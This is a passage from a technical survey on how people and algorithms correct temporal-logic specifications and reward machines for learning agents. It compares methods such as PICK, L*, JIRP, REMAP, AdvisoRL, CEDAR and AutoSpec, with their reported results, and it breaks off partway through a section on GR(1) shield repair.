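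The result for dates may somewhat overstate how well PICK works. In the access-policy study, people who judged examples were two to four times as likely as the control group to eliminate every candidate, although a correct one was always available. A tendency to reject everything lowers accuracy on most problems but produces the right answer for dates. Prasad and colleagues argue that ending with nothing is safer than ending with a subtly wrong policy. That's reasonable if the person notices the warning and tries again, though it makes correction slower. The researchers don't report completion times, because participants may have done other things during the task.

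The LTL study had a different design and is weaker evidence for the method. Its fifty participants, who weren't expected to know LTL, judged traces of coloured lights without seeing any formulas. Prasad and colleagues took the candidates from formulas that people had written in the two misconception studies by Greenman and co-workers, and used those studies' results for comparison.

| Group | Task | Correct answers |
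|---|---|---|
| 50 participants using PICK | Judge traces | 84 of 150 (56%) |
| LTL-trained participants, 2022 study | Write a formula | 104 of 240 (43%) |
| LTL-trained participants, later study | Write a formula | 59 of 134 (44%) |

The study shows that people with no training in LTL can arrive at a correct formula about as often as trained people write one. However, PICK users always had the correct formula among their candidates, while the earlier participants had to write one from scratch. The study also had no group that read the candidate formulas, so it can't show that judging traces works better than reading LTL formulas.

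Most of the advantage came from one problem, in which the red light has to be on in exactly one state. Trained people often write F(red ∧ X G ¬red), the same mistake as with the key that the agent must pick up exactly once. A trace in which the red light is on in two states exposes the mistake. On the other two problems, the differences weren't significant.

People who reached the correct formula judged a median of 8 traces with three candidates, 16 with seven and 14 with nine. The number of traces doesn't grow in proportion to the number of candidates, because each judgment counts for or against all of them. But 44% of the answers were wrong, even though one English sentence described each task and the correct formula was always available. People correcting their own specifications should know what they want better than these participants did, although no study has tested this with PICK.

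### Searching every formula up to a given size

A language model that offers four candidates may omit the right one. Roy and Huang avoid relying on such a small set by considering every LTLf formula up to a chosen size and nesting depth. The size is the number of operators and propositions, with a negated proposition counting as one. Their method has these steps:

1. The teacher, who knows the intended behaviour, labels a few traces as acceptable or not.
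2. The program builds formulas from smaller ones and keeps those that agree with all the labels. This set is the version space. The smallest formula in it becomes the hypothesis.
3. The program compares the hypothesis with a rival from the version space. If no trace distinguishes them, it discards the rival without asking anything.
4. Otherwise the teacher labels a distinguishing trace. The program removes every formula that disagrees with the label, and if the hypothesis is among them, the rival takes its place.
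5. The program repeats the comparison until every remaining formula is equivalent to the hypothesis.

Roy and Huang prove that this procedure ends with a formula equivalent to the target. Correct labels never remove the target, and each question removes at least one group of equivalent formulas. If there are N groups at the start, only the target's group is left after at most N − 1 questions. The proof assumes that the target is in the class of formulas searched, that the program finds a distinguishing trace whenever one exists, and that every label is correct.

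The main example is a robot that picks up and delivers objects. The target formula is G(pickup → X(¬pickup U deliver)), which requires a delivery after every pick-up, with no other pick-up in between. The initial labels mark the trace {pickup}, {deliver} as accepted and the trace {pickup, deliver} as rejected. Later, the hypothesis is G(pickup → F X deliver), which lets the robot pick up a second object before delivering the first. The program shows the teacher the trace {pickup}, {pickup}, {deliver}, the teacher rejects it, and the program replaces the hypothesis with the target formula.

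The program also accepts hints. In this run, it prompts the teacher to say whether a requirement is missing, and the teacher answers that the robot should deliver the object after picking it up. Roy and Huang take the translation of this answer into G(pickup → F deliver) as given, and the program first searches the formulas that require at least this. It needs 16 labels with the hint, including the two at the start, compared with 20 without it.

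No person took part in any of this. The teacher in the example and in all the experiments was a program that evaluated the target formula, so it never got tired or made a mistake. With this teacher, the method found all 36 targets in every run:

| | Arbitrary traces | Feasible traces in an environment |
|---|---|---|
| Targets | 20 | 16 |
| Successful runs | 100 of 100 | 80 of 80 |
| Mean number of labels | 16.2 | 12.5 |

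Each run started with ten traces to label, so it needed an average of only 6.2 or 2.5 more questions. For the largest targets, the program generated up to 5.1 million formulas but needed a mean of only 21 labels. So few labels can be enough because 20 answers that each halve the remaining formulas reduce a million to about one.

These results depend on comparing the hypothesis with every rival. In a variant that stopped when none of the top three rivals led to a question, success fell to as low as 64 of 100 runs on arbitrary traces and 40 of 80 in the environments. The variant often stopped too soon because all three rivals were the hypothesis written in a different form.

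The guarantee holds only if the size limit is large enough to include the target formula. If the limit is too low, the program can return a wrong formula that agrees with every label. In the experiments, Roy and Huang set the limit to one more than the size of the target, which a real user wouldn't know. Raising the limit takes much more computation and memory. With a limit of nine, a single run generated 31.4 million formulas and used 3.4 GB of memory. The formula for fetching the box, F(key ∧ X F(door ∧ X F box)), has size 10, which is larger than any of their targets, whose maximum size is 7. A correction often changes only a small part of a formula, so a program could keep the parts that the user trusts and search only for the rest, as in specification sketching. That would keep the search small, but it would fail if the mistake were in a trusted part.

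When Roy and Huang used correct hints to narrow the search, the program needed up to 16% fewer labels. Incorrect hints used in the same way reduced success to between 54% and 74% of runs, because the program could settle on a wrong formula before it reached the part of the formula class that contained the target. Incorrect hints did no harm when they only changed the order in which the program considered rival formulas. It is therefore safer to use a person's explanation of what went wrong to decide which formulas to consider first than to exclude formulas.

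### Correcting a translation piece by piece

Instead of reading a long formula whole, a user can also read it in small pieces, each next to the English it translates. *nl2spec* (Cosler, Hahn and colleagues, 2023) uses a language model to translate a sentence into LTL and list the fragments of the formula that correspond to particular phrases. The user can add, change or delete these sub-translations, and the model then translates the whole sentence again with the corrected ones in its prompt.

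One example sentence is "Whenever a holds, b must hold in the next two steps." The model translated it as G(a → X X b), which requires b exactly two steps after a. The expert who supplied the sentence meant G(a → (b ∨ X b)), which requires b at the same step as a or at the next one. Changing the translation of "b must hold in the next two steps" to b ∨ X b corrected the formula. The trace {a}, {b} would also have revealed the mistake, since the expert's formula accepts it and the model's rejects it.

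Five experts wrote 36 sentences that they expected to be difficult for a model to translate. Using Codex, an OpenAI model, nl2spec translated 16 of them correctly at the first attempt. Edits to the sub-translations raised the total to 31. The 15 repairs took 1.86 rounds on average and never more than three. Cosler and colleagues say they made these edits themselves, so they had the experts' formulas and a thorough knowledge of LTL. Such repairs are possible, but a user without this knowledge might not see that a fragment is wrong, or know what to replace it with.

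The 44% first-attempt success rate comes from a 2022 model, and newer models should do better. But they won't remove the ambiguity in the sentences themselves, and Cosler and colleagues found at least nine of the 36 ambiguous. Even a perfect translator can't tell which meaning of "in the next two steps" the writer intended.

In nl2spec, a language model still writes the final formula, so it may combine correct fragments incorrectly. *Translating Natural Language to Temporal Logics with Large Language Models* (Mendoza, Hahn and Trippel, 2024) presents SynthTL, a tool for checking hardware designs. SynthTL avoids this error by arranging the sub-translations in a tree. The root holds the whole description, and each branch replaces a phrase with a symbol. For example, the top of the tree might be G(P → X Q), with separate branches defining P and Q. A person checks each small formula and how the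 description was split, and then the program assembles the full formula mechanically.

The tree greatly reduces how much the person has to check. If ten phrases have three possible translations each, there are 3¹⁰ = 59,049 possible formulas, but the person only has to look at 30 fragments. In a case study, Mendoza and colleagues formalized a protocol for communication between parts of a chip. The description of one component led to about 7 × 10¹⁶ possible formulas. To reach a correct one with SynthTL, the person had to check 96 sub-translations and fix 18 formulas and 11 ways of splitting the text. The formulas that needed fixing were on average 3% of the size of the full specification.

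A model checker then compares the assembled formula with the hardware design and, if the design violates it, identifies the fragments that contribute to the violation. This locates errors much more precisely than reporting only that a formula with hundreds of symbols failed. However, it requires a design to compare with. The behaviour of a robot that is still learning can't be used instead, because the robot may violate a correct formula.

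Judging traces shows whether the formula matches what the author wants, whereas checking fragments only shows whether it matches the English description. If the author forgot to mention the vase, every fragment can be an accurate translation and the agent may still break the vase.

### Missing formulas, wrong answers and long traces

Judging traces would reveal the missing rule only if one of the candidates forbade breaking the vase, since otherwise all of them would agree on the run. Suppose PICK has only two candidates for the hospital robot, F a ∧ F b and F(a ∧ F b), and both are wrong. They disagree on {b}, {a}, and the author rejects it. They agree on {b}, {a}, {b}, so showing it to the author would not help PICK choose between them. After the author rejects another trace like {b}, {a} and accepts {a}, {b}, PICK selects F(a ∧ F b). The author has answered every question correctly but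 ends up with the faulty formula from the previous round of editing.

Ending with no candidates is therefore a useful warning, but PICK doesn't always end this way when the right formula is missing. One remedy is to keep judging traces after a winner emerges. Prasad and colleagues note that PICK can generate more traces that the winner accepts and more that it rejects, for users who want more assurance. In the hospital example, the accepted traces would include {b}, {a}, {b}, so the author might see that trace.

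Roy and Huang test the winning formula on random traces instead. If the teacher agrees with it on 60 random traces, the formula is wrong on at most 5% of traces from the same source, with 95% confidence. On arbitrary traces, 60 tests exposed all 44 wrong formulas that the variant with only three rivals had returned. In the environments, they exposed only 3 of 135 wrong formulas, because an agent that moves at random rarely produces a trace on which the formulas differ. Asking a person to judge 60 runs would also add back most of the effort saved by choosing the questions well.

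In Roy and Huang's method, one wrong label permanently removes the target. A person who independently misjudges each trace with 5% probability has a 44% chance of judging 16 traces without a mistake. PICK requires two downvotes to eliminate a candidate, so the right one survives a single mistake and its chance of remaining after 16 traces rises to 81%. This rule also requires more questions, since wrong candidates need two downvotes too. In preliminary studies with regular expressions, Prasad and colleagues found that many participants eliminated every candidate when one downvote was enough, and that raising the threshold to two reduced this noticeably. Neither rule helps if the mistakes have a common cause. An author who hasn't decided whether the robot may re-enter the ward will answer questions about re-entry differently from one day to the next, and one who has misunderstood the picture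 of the trace will be wrong every time.

Mendoza and colleagues object that traces of a complex formula are hard to judge. Prasad and colleagues reply that a long formula doesn't need long traces, since two or three states were enough to separate large candidates in their LTL study. That is a fair answer for coloured lights, which can change at any step, but an agent in a building has to walk from one event to the next. In Roy and Huang's environments, some of the incorrect hints conflicted with the target only on traces of 14 to 26 steps. Hiding the steps where nothing relevant happens would shorten the displayed traces, provided that the formula doesn't use the next-step operator X, for which every step counts.

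Accept-or-reject questions can't distinguish reward machines that differ only in their rewards. For the machine with the droppable key, a version that gives a reward of 0 for a drop and one that gives −0.1 accept the same traces, so both set differences are empty and the program would treat the two machines as equivalent. It could search for a trace on which their total rewards differ, such as {key}, {drop}. But the author would then have to say which total is right, and a difference of 0.1 on a two-step run doesn't show that one of the machines rewards the agent for picking up and dropping the key forever.

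## Relearning a reward machine from counterexamples

Both PICK and the program by Roy and Huang choose among formulas that a person, a language model or a search has already written. An automata learner builds a machine from labeled traces. Whenever somebody finds a trace that the current machine gets wrong, the learner builds a new machine, so nobody has to find the faulty transition or decide how to change it.

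### L* on the hospital robot

*Automata Learning from Preference and Equivalence Queries* (Hsiung, Biswas and Chaudhuri, 2023) describes how Angluin's L* learns a machine. L* keeps an observation table with traces as rows and possible continuations as columns. Each cell holds the teacher's verdict on the row's trace followed by the column's continuation. Two traces whose rows have identical entries lead to the same machine state, because the table does not distinguish them.

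Take the hospital robot again, which has to disinfect its wheels (a) before it enters the ward (b). Suppose the teacher has the correct rule in mind, F b ∧ (¬b U a). The two events never happen in the same step, and steps without events don't matter. L* then runs like this:

1. It starts with the empty trace as its only row and "nothing more" as its only column. It asks about the empty trace, {a} and {b}, and the teacher rejects all three. The first hypothesis has one state and rejects everything.
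2. The teacher returns the counterexample {a}, {b}, which should be acceptable. L* adds it to the rows together with its first step, {a}. The empty trace and {a} now have the same row, but a following {b} makes only the second acceptable. L* adds "then {b}" as a column, which separates them.
3. The second hypothesis has three states, *not disinfected*, *disinfected* and *done*. It accepts the same traces as F(a ∧ F b), the formula that the robot's author reached after one edit.
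4. The teacher returns {b}, {a}, {b}, which this hypothesis wrongly accepts. L* adds the trace and its beginnings to the rows. The empty trace and {b} have the same row so far, but {a}, {b} is an acceptable continuation only of the empty trace. L* adds it as a column.

The table now has four different rows:

| Trace | Nothing more | Then {b} | Then {a}, {b} | Machine state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
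| none | reject | reject | accept | not disinfected |
| {a} | reject | accept | accept | disinfected |
| {a}, {b} | accept | accept | accept | done |
| {b} | reject | reject | reject | failed |

The rows for longer traces repeat these four rows. The third hypothesis has one state for each row, and the teacher confirms that it is correct. Adding a reward of 1 to the arrow into *done* makes it a reward machine for the task.

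Each counterexample forces at least one new state, so a target with n states needs at most n − 1 counterexamples. L* needs more membership queries than that. It makes 10 to reach the second hypothesis and another 15 after the trace {b}, {a}, {b}. Of these 25 queries, 14 are about runs that begin with the robot entering the ward on dirty wheels. The author could settle all 14 by saying that such a run has already failed, but L* only accepts verdicts on single traces.

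None of the first 10 questions reveals the fault in the three-state machine, either. L* repairs the machine once somebody notices the trace {b}, {a}, {b} and gives it to L* as a counterexample.

### Using the environment's reward as the teacher

In reinforcement learning, the environment's reward can do the teacher's job automatically. Xu, Gavran and colleagues (2019), in *Joint Inference of Reward Machines and Policies for Reinforcement Learning*, use it this way in an algorithm called JIRP:

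1. The agent runs an episode with the help of the current machine, and the program records the labels and the rewards.
2. The program runs the labels through the machine. If the machine gives the same rewards, training continues.
3. If any reward differs, the program saves the episode as a counterexample. It then looks for the smallest machine that reproduces the rewards in all the saved counterexamples.
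4. The agent continues training with the new machine.

Finding the smallest machine is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. JIRP can use a SAT solver, a program that looks for values that make a logical formula true. The solver tries machines with one state, then two, and so on until one fits. For larger problems, JIRP uses a faster heuristic and adds counterexamples in batches.

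In one experiment, a simulated car had to reach its destination while obeying right-of-way rules at intersections. JIRP converged to optimal policies within 100,000 training steps, while the two baseline methods still earned almost no reward after up to two million steps. Xu and colleagues also prove that JIRP almost surely converges to an optimal policy if it can infer a minimal reward machine and the episodes are long enough.

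Because JIRP learns the smallest machine that fits its saved counterexamples, it can discard much of what a person drew. Suppose it starts from that person's four-state machine for the room with the locked door. Then the agent finds the door open, produces {key}, {}, {box}, and gets a reward of 1 from the environment where the machine gives 0. The smallest machine that fits this one saved counterexample has a single state and gives a reward of 1 whenever the agent takes the box. It leaves out the key and the door, and JIRP adds them back only if the agent later takes the box without them and gets no reward.

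JIRP learns only from counterexamples that happen to turn up. *Active Finite Reward Automaton Inference and Reinforcement Learning Using Queries and Counterexamples* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2020) presents AFRAI-RL, which also uses the membership queries of L*. Since L* needs yes-or-no answers and a reward machine outputs numbers, each query pairs labels with rewards, such as {key} with 0, {door} with 0 and {box} with 1. The answer is yes if the environment gives exactly these rewards for these labels.

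To answer a query, the program trains the agent on a temporary reward machine that gives a reward of 1 each time the agent reaches the next label in the query, so that the agent tries to produce the trace. If the query is still unanswered after 500 episodes, the program records "no", and it corrects this answer if the trace appears later.

On the first of three tasks in a simulated office, AFRAI-RL converged after about 200,000 steps, while JIRP failed to converge within a million. On the longest task, AFRAI-RL took about 4.0 million steps and JIRP about 4.5 million. The proof that AFRAI-RL converges doesn't cover these runs, because it requires episodes of at least 2^(|M|+1) · (|A|+1) − 1 steps, where |M| is the number of environment states and |A| the number of machine states. For an office with 108 cells, that is more than 10³³ steps, but the experiment's episodes had 200 to 800.

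### When the reward itself is wrong

Both algorithms treat the environment's reward as correct, so neither can detect errors in it. Suppose the author has replaced the earlier reward code, which gives 0.1 each time the agent picks up the key, with a reward machine that gives the bonus only once, but the environment still runs the old code. The agent picks up the key, drops it and picks it up again. The environment gives 0.1 for the second pick-up and the machine gives 0, so JIRP counts the run as a counterexample to the machine. The smallest machine that fits this run has one state and gives 0.1 for every pick-up. JIRP has relearned the bug, and converging to an optimal policy now means learning to drop and pick up the key repeatedly to collect the bonus.

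To correct a wrong reward, a person has to judge episodes in place of the environment. JIRP compares rewards after every episode, and a person can't check that many. AFRAI-RL needed about 1,000 episodes even on its easiest office task. The person would also have to give a number for every step, as the environment does, and people find this hard to do consistently.

### Comparing traces with REMAP

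Hsiung and colleagues avoid most of the numbers by asking for preferences. Their algorithm, REMAP, shows the teacher two traces, and the teacher says which is better or that they are equally good. Each cell in REMAP's symbolic observation table contains a variable instead of a verdict, and the teacher's answers become constraints on these variables.

In the hospital robot example, the possible outputs are 0 and 1. REMAP starts with three variables, one each for the empty trace, {a} and {b}. The teacher considers all three traces equally good, so REMAP replaces the variables with a single variable, x, in a step called unification. The table now has one distinct row, which gives a machine with one state and the output x.

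A constraint solver then chooses a value for x. Both 0 and 1 satisfy the constraints, so suppose it picks 0. The teacher returns {a}, {b} as a counterexample, with the correct output 1. REMAP introduces a variable y for this trace. The teacher prefers this trace to the empty trace, which gives y > x, so the only solution is now x = 0 and y = 1. After that, REMAP adds rows and columns as L* does, but compares variables instead of verdicts.

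If there were only two possible outputs, the preference y > x would determine both values. With the three outputs 0, 0.1 and 1, it leaves three solutions. Hsiung and colleagues therefore assume in their analysis that each counterexample comes with its correct output, so the teacher still has to provide a few numbers.

REMAP returns the smallest correct machine if the teacher's answers are consistent and the equivalence queries are exact. For a machine with n states and k possible outputs, it needs at most n + k − 1 equivalence queries. The number of preference queries grows no faster than mn² ln(mn²), where m is the length of the longest counterexample. In the experiments, the number of comparisons for N different traces was close to 0.2114 N ln N. At that rate, 10,000 traces would need about 19,500 comparisons, while L* would need 10,000 membership queries.

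A person can't answer an equivalence query exactly, so in another version the teacher checks random traces. To be 95% confident that the machine is wrong on at most 5% of traces, the teacher has to check 74 traces for the first query and 130 for the fifth. Learning the hospital robot's four-state machine could take all five queries, or 510 traces in total.

Hsiung and colleagues tested REMAP on 14 tasks in two grid worlds, with a program as the teacher. The version with exact equivalence queries always learned the correct machine, and the version with random checks did so more often as the number of checks increased.

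REMAP's comparisons would be harder for a human teacher than for a program, because they concern the output at the end of each trace, which for a reward machine is the reward for the last step. Suppose picking up the key earns 0.1. In one run the agent picks up the key, and in another it picks up the key and then waits for a step. Most people would call these runs equally good, but the correct answer for REMAP is that the first is better, because its last step earns 0.1 and the other's earns 0.

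### Starting from a partial machine

L*, JIRP and REMAP can all learn a reward machine without prior knowledge of the task, but the person making a correction usually knows most of the task. *Advice-Guided Reinforcement Learning in a non-Markovian Environment*, by Neider, Gaglione and colleagues, presents AdvisoRL, an extension of JIRP that lets the user supply that knowledge as one or more automata. An advice automaton accepts the traces that might earn a positive reward, and a trace that it rejects must not earn one.

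AdvisoRL looks for the smallest machine that agrees with both the saved counterexamples and the advice. For each number of states, it writes a logical formula with two main kinds of variables. One is true if label ℓ leads from state p to state q, and the other if the machine gives reward r for label ℓ in state p. The formula requires:

- exactly one next state and one reward for every state and label;
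- the observed rewards on every saved trace;
- no positive reward on any trace that an advice automaton rejects.

In one experiment, the agent had to visit the office locations b, d, b and g in that order. Each piece of advice named some of these locations in sequence. These are medians over 30 runs, except for the last column, which gives averages:

| Advice | Training steps | Time spent inferring machines | Machines inferred |
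|---|---|---|---|
| none | 454,500 | 149.0 s | 6.1 |
| b | 307,500 | 13.9 s | 5.0 |
| b, d | 189,000 | 1.7 s | 3.2 |
| b, d, b | 144,000 | 0.7 s | 2.3 |
| b, d, b, g | 142,500 | 0.5 s | 2.0 |

Advice that named only the final location, g, also reduced the number of training steps, but it increased the inference time.

If the agent earns a positive reward on a trace that an advice automaton rejects, AdvisoRL deletes the whole automaton and relearns the reward machine without it. Neider and colleagues report that the algorithm quickly eliminated incorrect advice and still converged to an optimal policy, but they give no figures for this test. AdvisoRL never deletes advice that is too permissive, but the only harm is that it has more machines to search.

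Because AdvisoRL deletes whole automata, it's safer to split advice into small ones. If the advice for the room is a single automaton for "key, then door, then box", AdvisoRL deletes all of it after a successful run through an open door, including the correct requirement to pick up the key. With separate automata for "key before box" and "door before box", it would delete only the one about the door.

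Like JIRP, AdvisoRL treats the environment's rewards as correct. If the author's advice rules out a reward for a second pick-up but the old reward code gives one anyway, AdvisoRL deletes the advice.

### CEDAR's division of labour

*CEDAR* (Chen, Velasquez and Trivedi, 2026) reduces the number of questions a person has to answer by having a language model, GPT-5.5, answer the membership queries. The user gives a Minecraft agent an instruction in English, such as "sleep at night". The model judges whether individual traces comply, and a learning algorithm called CAPAL builds an automaton from the answers. For constraints like this one, a person can supply counterexamples by annotating a recording, demonstrating a run or writing out a trace.

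After a counterexample, CEDAR stores the person's verdict so that it overrides the model's answer for that trace. CAPAL then looks for the earliest point where the automaton goes wrong, adds the rest of the trace to its table as a continuation, and rebuilds the automaton rather than editing individual transitions.

Three constraints had human counterexamples. The last column gives the most that L* would need for an automaton of that size if every membership answer were correct:

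| Constraint | Human counterexamples | States in the final automaton | Maximum for L* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sleep at night | 8 | 9 | 8 |
| Mine only at night | 5 | 5 | 4 |
| Stay in the windswept forest | 4 | 2 | 1 |

Four counterexamples is a lot for a two-state automaton. The comparison with L* is rough because CAPAL is a different algorithm, but it suggests that some of these counterexamples went to correcting the model's wrong answers. Another table in the paper gives three states instead of five for what seems to be the mining constraint, which would make the excess larger. One person, an author of the paper, supplied all 17 counterexamples. An ordinary user might need more or might not recognise a useful counterexample, and we can't tell from these counts how much two people would disagree.

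CAPAL is designed to tolerate some wrong answers. L* separates two traces as soon as one cell of their rows differs, but CAPAL separates them only if the share of differing cells exceeds a threshold. If the model's answers are wrong independently 5% of the time, two rows that should be identical will differ in 2 × 0.05 × 0.95 = 9.5% of cells on average. The threshold is this figure plus a margin that shrinks as CAPAL compares more cells. The drawback is that CAPAL can treat a real difference between two states as noise if it affects only a few continuations.

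A missing predicate is harder to deal with than a wrong answer. CEDAR has 1,429 symbols for Minecraft, and the language model selects those that seem relevant to the instruction, but the model can't add a predicate that nobody has programmed. For example, no automaton can express a task that requires three cobblestones without a predicate for having three.

If the predicate exists but the model leaves it out, execution may reveal the omission, and CEDAR then enlarges the alphabet and restarts the learner. Chen and colleagues warn that execution doesn't always reveal it. Suppose the instruction is to collect diamonds but sleep at night, and the alphabet has no symbol for night. An agent that works through the night still collects diamonds, so if the check tests only for diamonds, the run passes and the missing clause goes unnoticed.

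In a test on 44 validated skills, the overlap between the chosen alphabet and the correct one averaged 0.92, where a score of 1 means that either alphabet contains the other. At least some of the chosen alphabets therefore lacked a symbol from the correct one. Chen and colleagues did not measure how often such omissions go undetected.

### Wrong, conflicting and noisy answers

A learner that must fit every verdict builds any mistaken verdict into the machine's structure. Suppose the hospital robot's author accepts {a}, {a}, {b} but accidentally rejects {a}, {b}. Any machine that fits both verdicts must distinguish one disinfection from two, so the new machine requires the robot to disinfect its wheels twice. The author will see an unexpected state in the diagram but may not connect it with the mistaken verdict. Such a mistake is especially persistent in CEDAR, because a person's verdict overrides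 the model's even when the model was right.

If JIRP's sample contained conflicting verdicts on the same trace, no machine of any size would fit, and the search would keep adding states. CEDAR's published algorithm stores one overriding verdict per trace, so a later verdict would replace an earlier one without a warning. A warning would be useful because both verdicts may be right, and the vocabulary may lack a proposition that distinguishes the two cases.

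If a teacher prefers trace A to B, B to C, and C to A, REMAP's solver has no solution. But REMAP sorts the traces and skips comparisons whose results follow from earlier answers, so the teacher may never make the comparison that would expose the contradiction. Hsiung and colleagues leave inconsistent teachers to future work.

Prob-IRM, the algorithm for noisy sensors, can leave some examples unexplained. Parać and colleagues give each uncertain example a penalty, and the learner minimizes the length of the machine's description plus the penalties of the examples that the machine gets wrong. If accommodating an odd trace with a penalty of 2 takes six extra symbols, the learner leaves that trace unexplained. If the same six symbols accommodated four such traces, they would avoid a total penalty of 8, so the longer description would be worthwhile. Examples with an infinite penalty are certain,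 and the machine has to fit them.

In grid worlds with noisy labels, agents trained this way performed about as well as agents with handcrafted machines. Parać and colleagues apply the penalties to sensor errors, but they could also be applied to a person's verdicts, with a low penalty for "I think so" and a high one for "definitely". This would help with occasional mistakes, but not when the person and the language model misread an ambiguous instruction in the same way, because their answers would then agree. Chen and colleagues also mention this failure.

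### Recognising the new machine

A relearned machine can be correct but unfamiliar to the person who drew the old one. Neider and colleagues found an example in a simulated taxi task, where the passenger always starts at location A and wants to go to location B. Without advice, the learner produced a two-state machine that gives a reward of 1 when the taxi and passenger are both at B. This machine gives the correct reward on every run that can occur, but someone who had drawn "pick up the passenger, then deliver them" would no longer see the pick-up step.

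The loss also affected training. Agents with the two-state machine never reached the optimal reward, because the environment's state didn't show whether the passenger was in the taxi. When the advice mentioned the empty location A, the learner added a state for the pick-up, and the agents reached the optimal reward.

How much of the old machine remains depends partly on what the learner stores. In the hospital example, L* kept its table, so the three existing states stayed and the counterexample split a fourth state off from *not disinfected*. JIRP keeps only the counterexamples, so the room's four states could shrink to one. An author who wants to keep a familiar structure could give AdvisoRL the trusted parts of the old machine as advice, or save some of its good runs along with the counterexamples.

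Relearning can also lose the names of the states, since a learner doesn't produce names like *holding key*. JIRP already matches equivalent states of the old and new machines to carry over what the agent has learned, and the same matching could carry over names. A state without an equivalent would stay unnamed, which would at least show the author where to look. The author should still check the arrows of any state that keeps its name. In the hospital example, *not disinfected* remains after the correction, but its arrow for {b} now leads to *failed* instead of back to itself.

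## Repairs proposed by an algorithm and approved by a person

Relearning starts from a run that a person has judged. Other failures can be detected without that judgment, because no run of the robot satisfies the specification, no controller can guarantee it, or the agent never learns to meet it. An algorithm can then search for the smallest change that makes the specification satisfiable, realizable or learnable, and a person only has to approve the result. However, the easiest way to make a task achievable is often to weaken its requirements.

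### What counts as the smallest change

*On the Minimal Revision Problem of Specification Automata* (Kim, Fainekos and Sankaranarayanan, 2014) studies robots whose surroundings rule out every run that the specification accepts. Its algorithms repair the specification's automaton by deleting literals (propositions, with or without a "not") from the guards, which are the conditions on its transitions. Each deletion loosens a guard, so the revised automaton accepts everything the original did and usually more. The distance between the two automata is the number of deleted literals.

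The search works on pairs of a robot state and an automaton state. Where a guard blocks the step from one pair to the next, the algorithm records which literals it would have to delete to allow the step. It then looks for the path with the fewest deletions that reaches an accepting state and can keep returning to it. Kim and colleagues prove that this problem is NP-complete. It is hard partly because a deletion counts only once, however often the path relies on it, so a step that requires many deletions may allow later steps without any new ones. Their approximation, a variant of Dijkstra's shortest-path algorithm, runs in polynomial time and found the best revision in most of their tests.

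Another measure is the number of traces that the new specification accepts and the old one rejected. In a constructed example, a robot has to visit the kitchen and the lab without ever driving over a wet floor, which gives the formula G ¬wet ∧ F kitchen ∧ F lab. One day, the only way to either room is wet. At each step the robot is in exactly one of four places: the dry corridor, the wet floor, the kitchen or the lab. Two repairs make the task possible:

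| Repaired formula | Literals deleted | Newly accepted traces of five steps |
|---|---|---|
| F kitchen ∧ F lab | 1 | 390 |
| G ¬wet | 2 | 63 |

The first repair deletes less, but the second adds fewer traces. The second is also absurd, since the robot can satisfy it by never leaving the corridor. Counting traces is also unreliable, because the ranking reverses with three steps instead of five, when the first repair adds 6 traces and the second adds 15.

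Comparing the sets of traces can't rank the two repairs, because each accepts some traces that the other rejects. Kim and colleagues therefore count deletions. Two revisions can both be minimal as sets of traces even though one needs more edits than the other.

The robot's owner would probably prefer a third repair, such as replacing G ¬wet with G(wet → X ¬wet), which lets the robot cross a narrow wet patch but not stay on it. Deleting literals can't produce this formula because it contains a new condition. A minimal repair is therefore minimal only among the edits the algorithm considers.

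In *Revision of Specification Automata under Quantitative Preferences*, Kim and Fainekos (2014) let the user give each proposition a value in advance. The algorithm then minimizes either the sum of the deleted values or the largest of them. Suppose the owner gives the dry floor a value of 5 and each of the two rooms a value of 3. Minimizing the sum means giving up the dry floor (5 against 6), but minimizing the maximum means giving up both rooms (3 against 5). Kim and Fainekos show that minimizing the maximum takes polynomial time, while minimizing the sum is intractable in general. Faster computation is a poor reason to choose the maximum, since an owner who rates each room at 3 may still care a great deal about losing both.

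### Stricter specifications that are easier to learn

An agent may fail at a task that is possible but too loosely specified. *Automating the Refinement of Reinforcement Learning Specifications* (Ambadkar, Žikelić and Verma, 2025) presents AutoSpec, which makes such specifications stricter. AutoSpec takes an environment, a specification, a learning algorithm and the success probability p that the user wants. The specification is written in SpectRL, a language that builds tasks from "achieve b", "ensuring b" (b has to hold throughout), sequences and alternatives.

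Any SpectRL specification translates into a graph. Its nodes are regions of the environment, and each arrow is a small task, to get from one region to another without leaving a safe area. The learning algorithm trains a policy for each arrow. If a policy succeeds with probability below p, AutoSpec samples some of its runs and tries the changes in this table from top to bottom, with the first two as a single step:

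| Change | How AutoSpec computes it | Test case | Success before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shrink the target region | Keeps the part around the states that the agent reached | The goal includes a blocked room | 15% → 85% |
| Shrink the safe area | Removes the area around the last states of failed runs | The shortest path goes through a dangerous passage | 30% → 75% |
| Add a waypoint | Uses the midpoints of successful runs | A long route through several rooms | 20% → 90% |
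| Shrink the starting region | Separates successful starts from failed ones with a flat boundary | The goal is out of reach from some starts | 40% → 80% |
| Add a detour | Connects the start to another node that leads to the target | The direct path is blocked | 0% on the direct path |

Ambadkar and colleagues prove that every run satisfying the refined specification also satisfies the original. The new target and the new safe area each lie inside the old one, and a waypoint is an extra requirement. A detour adds an arrow, but the agent still travels from the same region to the same target within the old safe area. The refined specification can, however, inherit a loophole. If the original has no rule about the vase, the agent may learn to break it more reliably.

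On a task with several routes through 100 rooms, AutoSpec raised the success rate of the learning algorithm DiRL from almost 0% to about 60%. DiRL explores one arrow thoroughly before moving to the next. AutoSpec couldn't help LSTS, which spreads its effort over all the arrows, because LSTS never reached three of the regions and produced no successful runs to build on.

Ambadkar and colleagues set p to 0.99, and none of the success rates in the table reaches that threshold. Read literally, their algorithm would have discarded all of these changes, so the experiments presumably kept changes that improved the success rate without reaching the threshold. Shrinking the starting region differs from the other changes when it affects the start of the whole task, since an agent can't choose where it begins. Ambadkar and colleagues draw starting positions from the first region of the graph. If they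 did this after shrinking the region, part of the rise from 40% to 80% comes from leaving out the hard starts.

AutoSpec runs without user intervention, and the proof makes that fairly safe, but the resulting specification is harder to understand. A user who named a region "goal" gets back a shape that AutoSpec has cut out of a space with four or more dimensions, which will make the next correction by hand harder.

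### Repairing a specification while the agent runs

In *Adaptive GR(1)-Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning*, Georgescu, Goodall and colleagues (2025) repair the specification behind a shield, a program that checks each action an agent proposes and replaces any that would break the specification. They write the specification in GR(1), a fragment of LTL in which assumptions about the environment imply guarantees by the system. Both the assumptions and the guarantees can contain initial conditions, rules that relate one step to the next (under G), and goals that must keep recurring (under GF). Building a controller from a GR(1) specification takes polynomial time, compared with doubly exponential time for full LTL.

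Their first example is a pump that keeps a mine from flooding. Running it near methane could cause an explosion. The specification has two guarantees and two assumptions:

- Guarantee 1: G(highwater → X pump). When the water is high, the pump runs at the next step.
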